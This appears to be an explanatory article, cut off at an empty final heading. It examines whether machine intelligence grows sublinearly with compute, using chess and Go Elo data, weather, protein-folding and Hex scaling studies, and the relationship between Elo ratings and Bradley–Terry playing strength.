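# Measuring growth in machine intelligence and whether capability gains are sublinear

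## What does it mean to say that machine intelligence grows sublinearly?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapidly accelerating growth in AI abilities that would begin once AI systems could improve their successors. The idea dates from the early 1960s. One of the main objections is that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while machines' measured performance on tasks that seem to require intelligence has improved only in roughly equal steps. The usual example is the ratings of chess programs. If exponentially growing inputs produce only steady gains, then machines that work on improving machines may also produce only steady gains.

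The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended.

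Whether better machines lead to an explosion depends on how much each machine improves on the last. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is one unit better, the second designs one that is better by half a unit, the third by a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, yet the total gain never reaches two units. If each machine instead adds one full unit, intelligence grows steadily without limit. An explosion requires the gains themselves to grow, or each round to take less time than the one before.

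Good did make an assumption on this point, though only in passing. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people can make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. This assumes very generous returns, since doubling the input would raise the output from ordinary human ability to something far beyond any human.

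The computer scientist Ed Felten therefore treats the whole theory as "a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence" in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018), a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. "Singularity" is a common name for the moment when such growth would transform human life. Felten and the philosopher David Thorstad are the two main sources of the sceptical argument.

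### Four kinds of growth

Take four quantities that all start at 1 and all reach 2 after four years. Up to that point they look much alike. After *t* years they stand as follows:

| Type of growth | Formula | Year 0 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 + log₂(1 + *t*/4) | 1 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 1 + *t*/4 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 | 11 |
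| Exponential | 2^(*t*/4) | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Hyperbolic | 8/(8 − *t*) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite | – |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same percentage. The rate here is about 19% a year, so the quantity doubles every four years. Logarithmic growth never stops but keeps getting slower. In this example, the quantity reaches 3 in year 12, 4 in year 28 and 5 only in year 60. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks, from four years to two years, then one year, then six months, and the formula reaches infinity at a fixed date. This is the mathematical singularity from which the popular term comes.

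Whether growth counts as accelerating depends on how the rate is stated. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, distinguishes absolute growth, the amount added, from relative growth, the percentage added. Growth from 1 to 2 to 3 is constant in absolute terms, while growth from 1 to 2 to 4 is constant in relative terms. An exponential accelerates in absolute terms but holds steady in relative terms, and only the hyperbola accelerates in both. A straight line holds steady in absolute terms, but its relative growth falls. The linear quantity in the table grows by 25% in its first year and by a little over 2% in its 41st.

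Exponential growth can also be slow. Felten's example is a savings account at 1% interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even if it doubled every two years, it would need 20 years. Most writers on the intelligence explosion have imagined faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

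Felten doubts that machine intelligence will grow faster than exponentially, because almost nothing in nature or society does. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment on Felten's post that nearly every measure of human output has grown this way over the very long run, and that population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano seems to be right about the history, but Thorstad uses population as an example of how such growth ends. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite number of people by 2026, and the United Nations now expects the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. So faster-than-exponential growth does occur, but observing it for a period is poor evidence about how long it will last.

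### Sublinear in inputs and sublinear in time

"Machine intelligence grows sublinearly" can mean two different things, and people on both sides of the debate slide from one to the other.

Machine intelligence can grow sublinearly in inputs or in time. Capability is how well a system performs on some stated set of tasks. The input that matters most here is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running the system. Capability is *sublinear in inputs* if doubling the compute less than doubles the capability, and *sublinear in time* if the yearly gain shrinks as the years pass.

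A capability can grow sublinearly with compute but not with time, because compute is also growing. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown by a factor of five per year since 2020. Epoch also maintains a capability index, which uses results from many tests to estimate a single score for each model. The best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

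Suppose, for simplicity, that training compute alone drives the index. A developer starts with a model trained with 1 unit of compute. A year later, the best model uses 5 units and scores 14 points more. The best models of the next two years use 25 and 125 units, and each scores 14 points more than the one before. The first gain took 4 additional units of compute, and the third took 100. Returns to compute therefore diminish, since each doubling adds about six points no matter how much compute has already been used, but the index still rises by 14 points every year.

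In symbols, let capability be *C* = *a* · log *K*, where *K* is compute and *a* is a constant. If compute grows exponentially, so that *K* = *K*₀ · *g*^*t*, then

*C* = *a* · log *K*₀ + (*a* · log *g*) · *t*,

which is a straight line in *t*. The logarithm and the exponential cancel.

This is a large simplification. Epoch estimates that models without the newer "reasoning" training, in which a model learns to work through a problem at length before it answers, improve by only 6 points a year. Training compute has followed a single trend since 2020, so something other than its growth must explain much of the difference. Still, the example shows that the steady line depends on compute multiplying each year. If developers could add only 4 units of compute each year, going from 1 to 5 to 9 to 13, the same formula would give gains of 14 points, then about 5, then about 3. Capability would then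 be sublinear in both senses. Such a slowdown is a real possibility, because Epoch estimates that the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year.

A capability can grow sublinearly in inputs and still grow exponentially in time. If it rises with the square root of compute, for example, doubling the compute raises it by only 41%. But when compute grows fivefold a year, the capability grows 2.2-fold a year, which is exponential growth. The sceptical argument that exponential inputs produce only linear progress therefore depends on the much stronger claim that returns are logarithmic or worse.

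Some of the most optimistic people in the industry accept the stronger claim. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, states in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log" of the compute and data used to train and run it. He still sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop, because he also holds that the economic and social value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". He gives no measurement to support this claim about value. Sceptics and enthusiasts can therefore both accept that compute has diminishing returns, but they disagree about what a steady gain in capability is worth and what it can lead to.

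### The Elo rating

Chess became the standard example because chess players had a numerical scale of skill long before anyone argued about intelligence explosions. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised it for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. The rating predicts results. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d*, the stronger player's expected score per game is

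*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

When the ratings are equal, *d* is 0 and each player expects half the points. For a rating lead of 100, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1/1.56 gives 0.64, so the stronger player should take 64% of the points. A lead of 200 gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one.

The formula for predicting a score uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a gap of 100 points predicts the same score between two beginners as between two grandmasters. A rating is meaningful only relative to the pool of players in which it was calculated. A rating of zero does not mean an absence of skill, so it makes no sense to call a player rated 2,800 twice as good as one rated 1,400.

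A straight line on an Elo chart means that each year's best program beats last year's by about the same margin. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Felten, 2018) puts the historical rate for chess programs at about 50 points a year. At that rate, the Elo formula gives a new program an expected 57% of the points against the previous year's program and 95% against the program from ten years earlier.

### The argument against an explosion

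In his second post of January 2018, Felten shows a graph of computer chess ratings from the 1980s onwards and calls the trend remarkably linear over more than thirty years. Hardware improved exponentially over that time, and Felten says algorithms improved at a similar exponential pace. He sees the same pattern well outside chess. He estimates that computing power has increased about ten-billion-fold, but its effect on human health, for example, has been far more gradual because each doubling helps only a little with finding drugs or evaluating treatments.

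He then considers what would follow for Good's argument if "designing even better machines" is like chess, so that exponential improvement in a machine's intelligence brings only linear improvement in its performance as a designer. Machine intelligence would then grow barely faster than a straight line, and there would be no explosion. Felten does not claim to know that machine design is like this. He regards it as a question for computational complexity theory, the study of how much more one can achieve as computing resources increase. Having worked in that field, he finds diminishing returns "very plausible". He concludes that anyone who agrees with Good that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen has to explain why machine design should not follow the same pattern.

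That argument rests on one game and an analogy, but Thorstad also makes a broader claim. He argues that exponential growth in computing has led "at best to linear growth in performance" on almost any metric that might plausibly track intelligence. Besides chess, he cites results on Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, all from a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022).

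Thorstad's second argument doesn't rely on performance data. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Few people would say they did. Thorstad adds that anyone who makes this claim should explain what notion of intelligence makes it true, and why intelligence in that sense should bring a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines.

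The transistor argument is effective against proportionality, but it supports less than Thorstad concludes from it. He writes that if intelligence grows sublinearly in computing capacity, then exponential growth in intelligence would require faster-than-exponential growth in that capacity. This is true when returns are logarithmic, because capability then doubles only when compute is squared. Four successive doublings could take compute from 10 units to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, then 10 quadrillion. His claim is false if intelligence grows with the square root of capacity. A 33-million-fold increase in transistors would then make computers about 5,700 times more intelligent, and the growth would still be exponential. Perhaps 5,700 sounds absurd too, but it is hard to say why, or what number would sound right, until someone defines a unit of intelligence. Thorstad's conclusion therefore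 depends on the performance data, which are supposed to show that returns are logarithmic and not just less than proportional.

Put together, the two versions give roughly this argument:

1. The inputs to AI, above all computing power, have grown exponentially for decades.
2. Over the same period, performance on tasks such as chess and weather prediction has grown at most linearly.
3. The scales that show this, such as the Elo rating, are the natural scales for the skills in question.
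4. Performance on such tasks is a fair guide to general intelligence.
5. So general intelligence has grown at most linearly while its inputs grew exponentially.
6. Designing better AI systems obeys the same rule as the other tasks.
7. So machines that improve their successors will not cause an intelligence explosion, unless their inputs grow faster than exponentially.

One can test this argument in four places, most obviously its data. The data cover only five tasks, and a trend that holds for chess programs up to 2018 may not hold for the general-purpose language models that came later. Thorstad says that defenders of the intelligence explosion who dislike his metrics "are welcome to supply alternative metrics" that show consistent exponential increase, though he wrote in 2024 that so far "no plausible metrics have been provided."

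The choice of unit is more awkward for the sceptics. Felten concedes that exponentiating every Elo rating gives a scale that makes exactly the same predictions, and that the same chess history is exponential on that scale. He defends Elo as the more natural choice. Without some such defence, "linear" in the second premise describes the scale as much as the machines' progress.

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense, and in a footnote he suggests one possible definition, the AI researcher François Chollet's, which is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A chess rating also does not measure that efficiency. A program can gain a thousand points without getting better at learning anything else, and a system could in principle become a much faster learner while its score on a particular test barely changed.

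Finally, a sceptic who is right about everything else could still be wrong about self-improvement. One commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, grants that each doubling of intelligence may be harder than the one before, but argues that progress can still accelerate if the AI systems' research output grows faster than the difficulty.

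## How much has more computing power improved performance in games and forecasting?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared compute with performance in the five fields that Thorstad cites. They were studying how much progress depends on Moore's law (the long trend of chips getting exponentially more powerful for the same price) and what would happen if it ended, not the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They concluded that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the improvement in these fields, and that linear gains in performance require exponentially more compute.

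### Five fields

For each field they fitted the line

performance = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(compute),

where *b* is the improvement that goes with ten times as much compute. A good fit means that returns were logarithmic.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Change per tenfold compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | +242 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | +246 | 49% |
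| Weather, 3 days ahead | Temperature error, °F | 22 | −0.33 | 94% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | Temperature error, °F | 18 | −0.30 | 73% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Share of successful wells | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

The chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program for an IBM mainframe to Komodo in 2019. Compute, measured in positions examined per second, grew by 38% a year while ratings rose by about 38 points a year. The Go data begin in 1990 because earlier records rarely include the hardware, and the authors inferred ratings from the ranks of human opponents and the number of handicap stones. The weather data come from NOAA, the US government's forecasting agency, whose three-day temperature forecasts were off by an average of 5.8 °F in 1972 and 3.0 °F in 2017. The oil data cover BP's exploratory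 offshore wells. The authors had also meant to study ExxonMobil, Total and Chevron, but they had too few data points for the first two and did not trust Chevron's figures.

One reason to expect logarithmic returns to compute in chess is that programs search a branching tree of possible moves. If each side has ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means evaluating 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means a million. Each further turn takes ten times the compute, so the depth of search grows with the logarithm of compute. If each extra turn adds about the same number of rating points, ratings rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.

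Doubling a weather model's resolution takes about eight times the compute, so resolution grows with the cube root of compute. As compute grew exponentially, so did resolution. The leading European model divided the atmosphere into blocks 210 kilometres wide in 1979 and 9 kilometres wide in 2016. But forecast errors fell only slowly, presumably in part because small errors about today's weather can grow into large ones in next week's forecast.

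Thompson and colleagues also tried a power law, the form economists usually assume, in which performance is proportional to compute raised to a fixed exponent. It fit about as well as the logarithm, with tiny exponents ranging from 0.02 for seven-day weather forecasts to 0.11 for oil. For three-day forecasts, the power law explains 92% of the variation and the logarithm 94%. For Go, the power law explains 63% and the logarithm 49%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because one model predicts performance and the other predicts its logarithm. The sceptical argument depends on returns being logarithmic or worse, which these data cannot establish.

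The two formulas nearly agree over the observed range but diverge beyond it. If each tenfold increase in computing power removed 0.33 °F of error, the 3 °F left in 2017 would vanish after about nine more increases, and no forecast can be perfect. Under the power law, each tenfold increase removes 8% of the remaining error, which is at least possible. Accepting the power law does little to weaken the sceptics' case, though, because its exponent is so small that halving the error takes about 300 million times as much compute. At the rate NOAA's computing power grew, that would take nearly half a century.

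### What else was improving at the time?

The figures of 49% to 94% describe how closely performance followed compute. Two things that both rise steadily for decades will follow each other closely even if neither affects the other. Algorithms improved over the same years as hardware, and so did the satellites and weather stations that supply forecasters' data. A regression with compute as its only explanatory variable attributes the effects of all these improvements to compute. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that their result covers computing power "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

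The gains from better algorithms and more computing power can be hard to separate, as they are in Go. In 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by sampling many possible continuations. The method works well across many processors at once, so in 2008 the developers of the Go program MoGo ran it on supercomputers. They used more computing power because of the new algorithm, and it is not clear how to divide the resulting gain between the two.

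The paper gives two reasons to think that more compute caused the improvements. Engineers in these fields have run experiments in which more compute improved results. NOAA, for example, can test how much a longer calculation improves a forecast before it buys a faster machine. Organisations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, which they would be unlikely to do if there were no benefit. These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but they don't support a particular percentage.

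An appendix to the paper contains a harder test, which compares changes instead of levels. If compute drives performance, the programs that gained the most compute over their predecessors should also have improved the most. In chess, the gain per tenfold increase in compute drops from 242 points to 93 on this test, and the share of variation that compute explains drops from 88% to 3%. The effect remains stronger in Go, where the gain is 209 points and compute explains 24% of the variation. In weather prediction, a clear effect remains only for the three-day forecasts. The authors object that the test allows programmers no time to learn to exploit new hardware, which is fair, but the drop in chess is still large.

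The oil result is less certain than it looks because it depends on separating two large, opposite trends that ran side by side for two decades. Wells get harder to find as companies exhaust the easy sites, and with constant computing power BP's success rate would have fallen by an estimated 14 percentage points a year. BP's computing power grew by about 70% a year, which is estimated to have raised the success rate by roughly 10 points a year. A modest error in the estimate of one trend would shift the estimate of the other. When the analysis uses changes instead of levels, the estimated benefit of a tenfold increase in computing power falls from 43 points to 22.

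### Protein folding and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which biologists try to predict from the chain. Teams compete to do this in a recurring contest called CASP, whose judges score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how well it matches the real structure. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers from the contest but could establish the compute for only five systems, including Google DeepMind's neural-network programs AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. They estimated the first AlphaFold's compute by multiplying another program's by four, and they warn that the true figure may be much higher.

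The five systems differ in compute by a factor of 100,000, so the fitted line implies a gain of about 33 points from the smallest to the largest. The paper's appendix also has data on how much an older program gains just by running longer. Rosetta@home, a project that borrows time on thousands of computers, ran one method with increasing amounts of compute. The text gives the benefit as 3% to 8% per tenfold increase, but the coefficients in the accompanying table come to only 0.3 to 0.8 points on the 100-point scale. At the table's rates, 100,000 times the compute would have added between 1.5 and 4 points. On the hardest proteins, where Rosetta began at about 32 points, reaching even 50 would have taken about 60 tenfold increases.

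So the improvement up to AlphaFold 2 owed much more to new methods than the figure of 6.7 points suggests. Compute still mattered, because training a large neural network takes a great deal of it and Rosetta had no comparable way to use so much. But the figure reflects changes in both methods and compute, so it is a poor guide to what ten times the compute would do for any one system. Five data points are also weak evidence for a law.

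### Old chess programs on new machines

Chess allows a cleaner test, because old programs still run and anyone can slow a new one down.

The longest consistent record comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the top program on the association's list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The ratings rise very regularly except in 2008, when the best rating jumped by about four years' worth of progress. The association had moved some programs to a faster computer just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Both changes contributed to the jump, and separating their effects requires other lists, whose testers did not change their hardware. Those lists also show a jump at around that time, but it is smaller by roughly the 120 points that the average program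 on the Swedish list gained that year.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, simulated how Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, would play on slower machines. Its rating was about 3,400 at modern speeds and 2,850 at the speed of a 486 desktop computer from 1994. The lower rating matches the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips. Hippke estimates that better software improved play as much as 100 to 1,000 times more compute would have, which is about ten years of hardware progress.

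Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, then tried to estimate how much of the progress in chess programs came from compute and how much from algorithms. On a rating list that compares many programs, Stockfish 13, from 2021, was 379 Elo points above Stockfish 3, from 2013. The gap was 631 points in the developers' own tests, where Stockfish plays only other versions of itself. A good desktop processor of 2021 ran the program about eight times as fast as one from 2013. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points, and it needed 32 times the compute to match Stockfish 13. Since 189 is half of 379 and 30% of 631, Hippke concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress and algorithms the rest.

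This split seems to overstate hardware's share. Both gaps were measured with the two versions running at equal speed, so they reflect software alone, and the 189 points from faster processors must be added to them. Hardware then accounts for between 23% and 33% of the total.

A comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. Rebel 6, a leading program of the mid-1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern processor. It drew 18 and won none, which puts it about 940 points behind, at a rating of roughly 2,690. On a Pentium of its own day, it was rated 2,415. About 200 times the compute therefore added some 275 points, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish 13 on a new one. Slowing down the new program instead of speeding up the old one could give a different share, because programmers tune each program to the machines they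 have. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that compute accounted for 88% of the improvement.

They also show what happens to a program that nobody improves. Chess programmers have a rule of thumb that doubling the speed adds about 70 points, and the slope that Thompson and colleagues found, 242 points per tenfold increase, comes to 73 per doubling. For a fixed program, however, the gain depends heavily on how fast it already is. Tests of the program Houdini 3 gave these results:

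| Positions examined per move | Elo gained by the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

At the highest speed Hippke tried, doubling the thinking time gained Stockfish 8 only 14 Elo points. So for a fixed program, Elo rises more slowly than the logarithm of compute. The historical charts show a straight line because programmers kept writing new programs that made better use of faster machines.

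### Hex, where compute is the only thing that changes

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, varied the compute used to train programs, whereas Hippke varied the speed at which finished programs play. Jones used the same learning algorithm throughout, a version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns a game entirely by playing against itself. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

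Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had each pair of snapshots play 1,024 games. Another program, MoHex, can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones knew the exact upper limit of performance.

The pattern was the same on every board. Networks with very little training play no better than chance. Past a certain amount of compute, the best rating achieved rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 500 Elo points per tenfold increase, until it levels off at perfect play. In the range where ratings are rising, a player with twice the compute of its opponent wins about two-thirds of the games.

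Jones points out that a trivial game gives the same odds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two times in three. Perhaps a network trained with more compute has a larger stock of strategies, and the better strategy wins. Jones treats the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds the same odds in other games.

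Each step up in board size adds 500 rating points to the gap between random and perfect play and multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, but the slope gets no flatter. Compute during play can also replace compute during training. With ten times more training, a network reached the same rating with about one-fifteenth of the search at each move. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar work by Neumann and Gros, who found that the ratings of AlphaZero players also rise with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

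Jones's experiments are better evidence for logarithmic returns, in Elo points, than any of the historical data, because only compute could have caused the gains. They also show that logarithmic returns can differ greatly in size, since the slope in Hex is twice the one Thompson and colleagues found for chess. Winning two games in three after a single doubling of compute may not seem like a poor return, but whether it is one depends on whether Elo is the right unit.

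### The limit of perfect play

Felten argues in a post for Princeton CITP that chess ratings have a ceiling because perfect play must exist, even though nobody knows what it looks like. In every position, at least one move leads to the best result the player can still force, and a player who always found such a move could not improve. Suppose a player makes a mistake in 1% of positions and a game lasts 50 moves, so that the player errs about once every two games. Against a perfect opponent, the player should get half the points in the error-free games and at worst lose all the others, which gives a score of at least 25%. By the Elo formula, a player who scores 25% is about 200 points below the opponent, so a program with a low error rate cannot be far below the ceiling.

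Felten took his ceiling for chess ratings from the computer scientist Ken Regan, who calls it the "rating of God". In *Truth From Zero?*, Regan (2017) puts it no higher than 3,500 or 3,600. His model relates players' ratings to the size of their errors, and the relationship is regular enough that he can extrapolate to a player who makes none. He also thinks, on intuitive grounds, that a slightly randomised version of the best programs would draw often enough to score 10% to 15% against any opponent. A score of 10% corresponds to a gap of about 380 points, so with Stockfish at 3,226, perfect play would be rated about 3,600.

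With Stockfish at around 3,400 and ratings rising by 50 points a year, Felten expected growth to level off within a few years. But he seems to have mixed two rating scales. The 3,226 in Regan's calculation is from TCEC, a chess program championship whose ratings Regan considers closer to the human scale. On a different list, the same programs had ratings above 3,400. On Regan's scale, the remaining room for growth was almost twice as large as Felten thought.

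Ratings did keep rising for a while. Stockfish 11 was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier. Gains have slowed a great deal since then. Hippke found that the best program was rated 3,745 in July 2021 on the fast-games list kept by CCRL, a group of volunteer testers. In May 2026 the top program on that list, Stockfish 17.1, was rated 3,792 (CCRL, 2026), a rise of 47 points in almost five years. Felten was right that the line would flatten, though it happened later and at a higher rating than he expected.

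The absolute value of a rating means little, because it depends on the opponents and starting positions. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, and 3,829 in another variant, Chess324. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, predicts that no chess player or machine will ever pass 4,000, because a strong enough player can always steer the game to a draw. A difference of two dozen points in either direction on one of these lists would not settle whether that prediction is right.

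Friedel's point about draws explains much of the slowdown. Schröder's *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports 27,000 games in which Stockfish 18 won 8,829, lost 1,398 and drew 16,773. It won more than six times as often as it lost, but because 62% of the games were draws, it scored only 63.8%, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 points. Counting only the wins and losses, its lead would have been 320 points.

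The effect is even clearer between successive versions. On a hobbyist's list, SCCT (2026), Stockfish 18 drew 73% of its games and came out just 3 points above Stockfish 17. The Stockfish developers measured a gain of up to 46 points between the same versions, with four times as many pairs of games won as lost. They start their test games from deliberately unbalanced openings and have the programs play each opening from both sides, so draws are less likely and a small difference in skill still decides games. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gained up to another 44 points on such a test. Programs this strong rarely lose to each other from ordinary openings, so most of the improvement doesn't show up in those games.

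Go has had no such problem so far. Regan notes that AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, reached a rating of 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human players, while AlphaZero was less than 700 points above them in chess. He attributes the difference to the frequency of draws in chess. One can still measure progress in chess by how long a program needs to reach a given standard. According to its developers, Stockfish 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality.

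## Does the choice of unit decide whether growth is linear or exponential?

In chess, the choice of unit does decide whether growth is linear or exponential. An Elo rating is the logarithm of another measure of skill, called playing strength, so results that form a straight line in ratings form an exponential curve in strengths. Felten concedes this in his Princeton CITP post, where he calls the strength scale "ExpElo". Exponentiating the measurements of any quantity turns a straight line into an exponential, and taking logarithms does the reverse.

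### Elo ratings and playing strength

The scale of strengths is older than the Elo rating. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 as a way of rating chess players, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). Its usual name comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who set out the same model in 1952. Each player has a strength γ, a positive number, and player *i*'s expected score against player *j* is

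*E* = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

A player of strength 3 should therefore score three-quarters of the points against a player of strength 1. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) compare this to a lottery in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* and credit the image to the philosopher Toby Ord. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to its strength, and a single draw decides the winner.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by γᵢ gives *E* = 1 / (1 + γⱼ/γᵢ). This is the Elo formula, provided that

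rating = 400 · log₁₀(γ).

Every 400 rating points thus multiply strength by ten, and every 120.4 points (400 times the logarithm of 2) double it. Felten's historical rate of 50 points a year multiplies strength by 10^(50/400), or 1.33. That is growth of 33% a year, with a doubling every 2.4 years. For a program that starts at 2,000 and improves at this rate, the two scales look like this:

| Year | Elo rating | Playing strength (year 0 = 1) |
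|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 18 |
| 20 | 3,000 | 316 |
| 30 | 3,500 | 5,623 |

Arpad Elo knew that the two scales were interchangeable. *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (Elo, 1978) lists the same three players on both. A novice is rated 1,000 on both scales, an expert 2,000 on one and 316,200 on the other, and a world champion 2,700 and 17,780,000. Elo remarks that most chess players' relative strength "is certainly not flattered by the direct ratios".

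### How much strength does a doubling of compute buy?

Exponentiating the ratings makes progress exponential in time, but it doesn't necessarily remove diminishing returns to compute. Suppose each doubling of compute adds *b* Elo points. Strength then grows by a factor of 10^(*b*/400), which equals 2^(*b*/120.4), every time compute doubles. In other words,

strength ∝ compute^(*b*/120.4).

When each doubling of compute adds about 120 points, the exponent is 1 and strength is proportional to compute. Strength is sublinear in compute if a doubling adds fewer points, even in the exponentiated unit, and grows faster than compute if it adds more.

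Neumann and Gros (2022) used this relationship to interpret their AlphaZero experiments in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. In the board games Connect Four and Pentago, strength rose in proportion to training compute raised to the power 0.55. They suggest that other researchers had sometimes overlooked such power laws because they appear as logarithmic curves on an Elo chart.

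The table applies the rule to the results from the previous section, with one hypothetical case for comparison.

| Case | Elo points per doubling of compute | Exponent | Strength multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 at the highest speed tested | 14 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| Hypothetical program | 40 | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 66 | 0.55 | 1.46 |
| Chess, 1957–2019 (Thompson and colleagues) | 73 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
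| Go, from 1990 (Thompson and colleagues) | 74 | 0.62 | 1.53 |
| Strength proportional to compute | 120 | 1 | 2 |
| Hex (Jones) | 150 | 1.25 | 2.38 |
| Houdini 3, from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move | 303 | 2.52 | 5.72 |

In the historical data for chess and Go, returns to compute diminish whether progress is measured in strength or in Elo points. In strength, they diminish only mildly, as a square root does. The argument against an explosion requires logarithmic returns, which appear only when progress is measured in Elo points.

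In Hex, strength grows faster than compute. On Jones's slope, a player with twice the compute of its opponent has 2.38 times the strength and should win 70% of the games, a little more than the two-thirds he gives as a rule of thumb. The most controlled of these experiments therefore shows steeply diminishing returns in Elo but increasing returns in strength. His toy game of drawing random numbers works like the lottery, with compute as the number of tickets, and has an exponent of exactly 1. Neumann and Gros don't know why compute helps so much more in Hex than in their own games, but they suggest that the type of game or the design of the networks might explain it.

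### What kind of scale is a chess rating?

Elo's book uses a classification of scales by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An *ordinal* scale gives only an order, like a weekly ranking of football teams. On an *interval* scale, equal differences mean the same thing throughout, as with degrees Celsius. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so multiples make sense, as with weight or temperature in kelvins. Calling growth linear requires at least an interval scale, and saying that something grew by 10% requires a ratio scale.

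Ratings form an interval scale and strengths a ratio scale, on which a player of strength zero would lose every game. Both depend on odds multiplying, so that if A is a two-to-one favourite against B, and B is a two-to-one favourite against C, then A must be a four-to-one favourite against C. Jones notes that this can fail completely, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival and loses to the other, and ratings provide no useful information.

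The assumption fits chess much better, though it is uncertain for large gaps. Elo originally based his system on the bell curve, which gives almost the same predictions as the present formula for players who are close together. At a gap of 600 points, the bell curve makes the stronger player a 58-to-1 favourite, while the present formula gives 31 to 1. Elo thought the present formula might be slightly more realistic, but there were too few games between such unequal players to decide. On the bell curve, odds don't multiply from one opponent to the next, and no single strength per player will reproduce them. The 5,623-fold gain in the table above relies on odds multiplying, because it chains together many small comparisons over thirty years, and nobody has checked it by playing the first program against the last until the older one won a game.

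### Is either unit the natural one?

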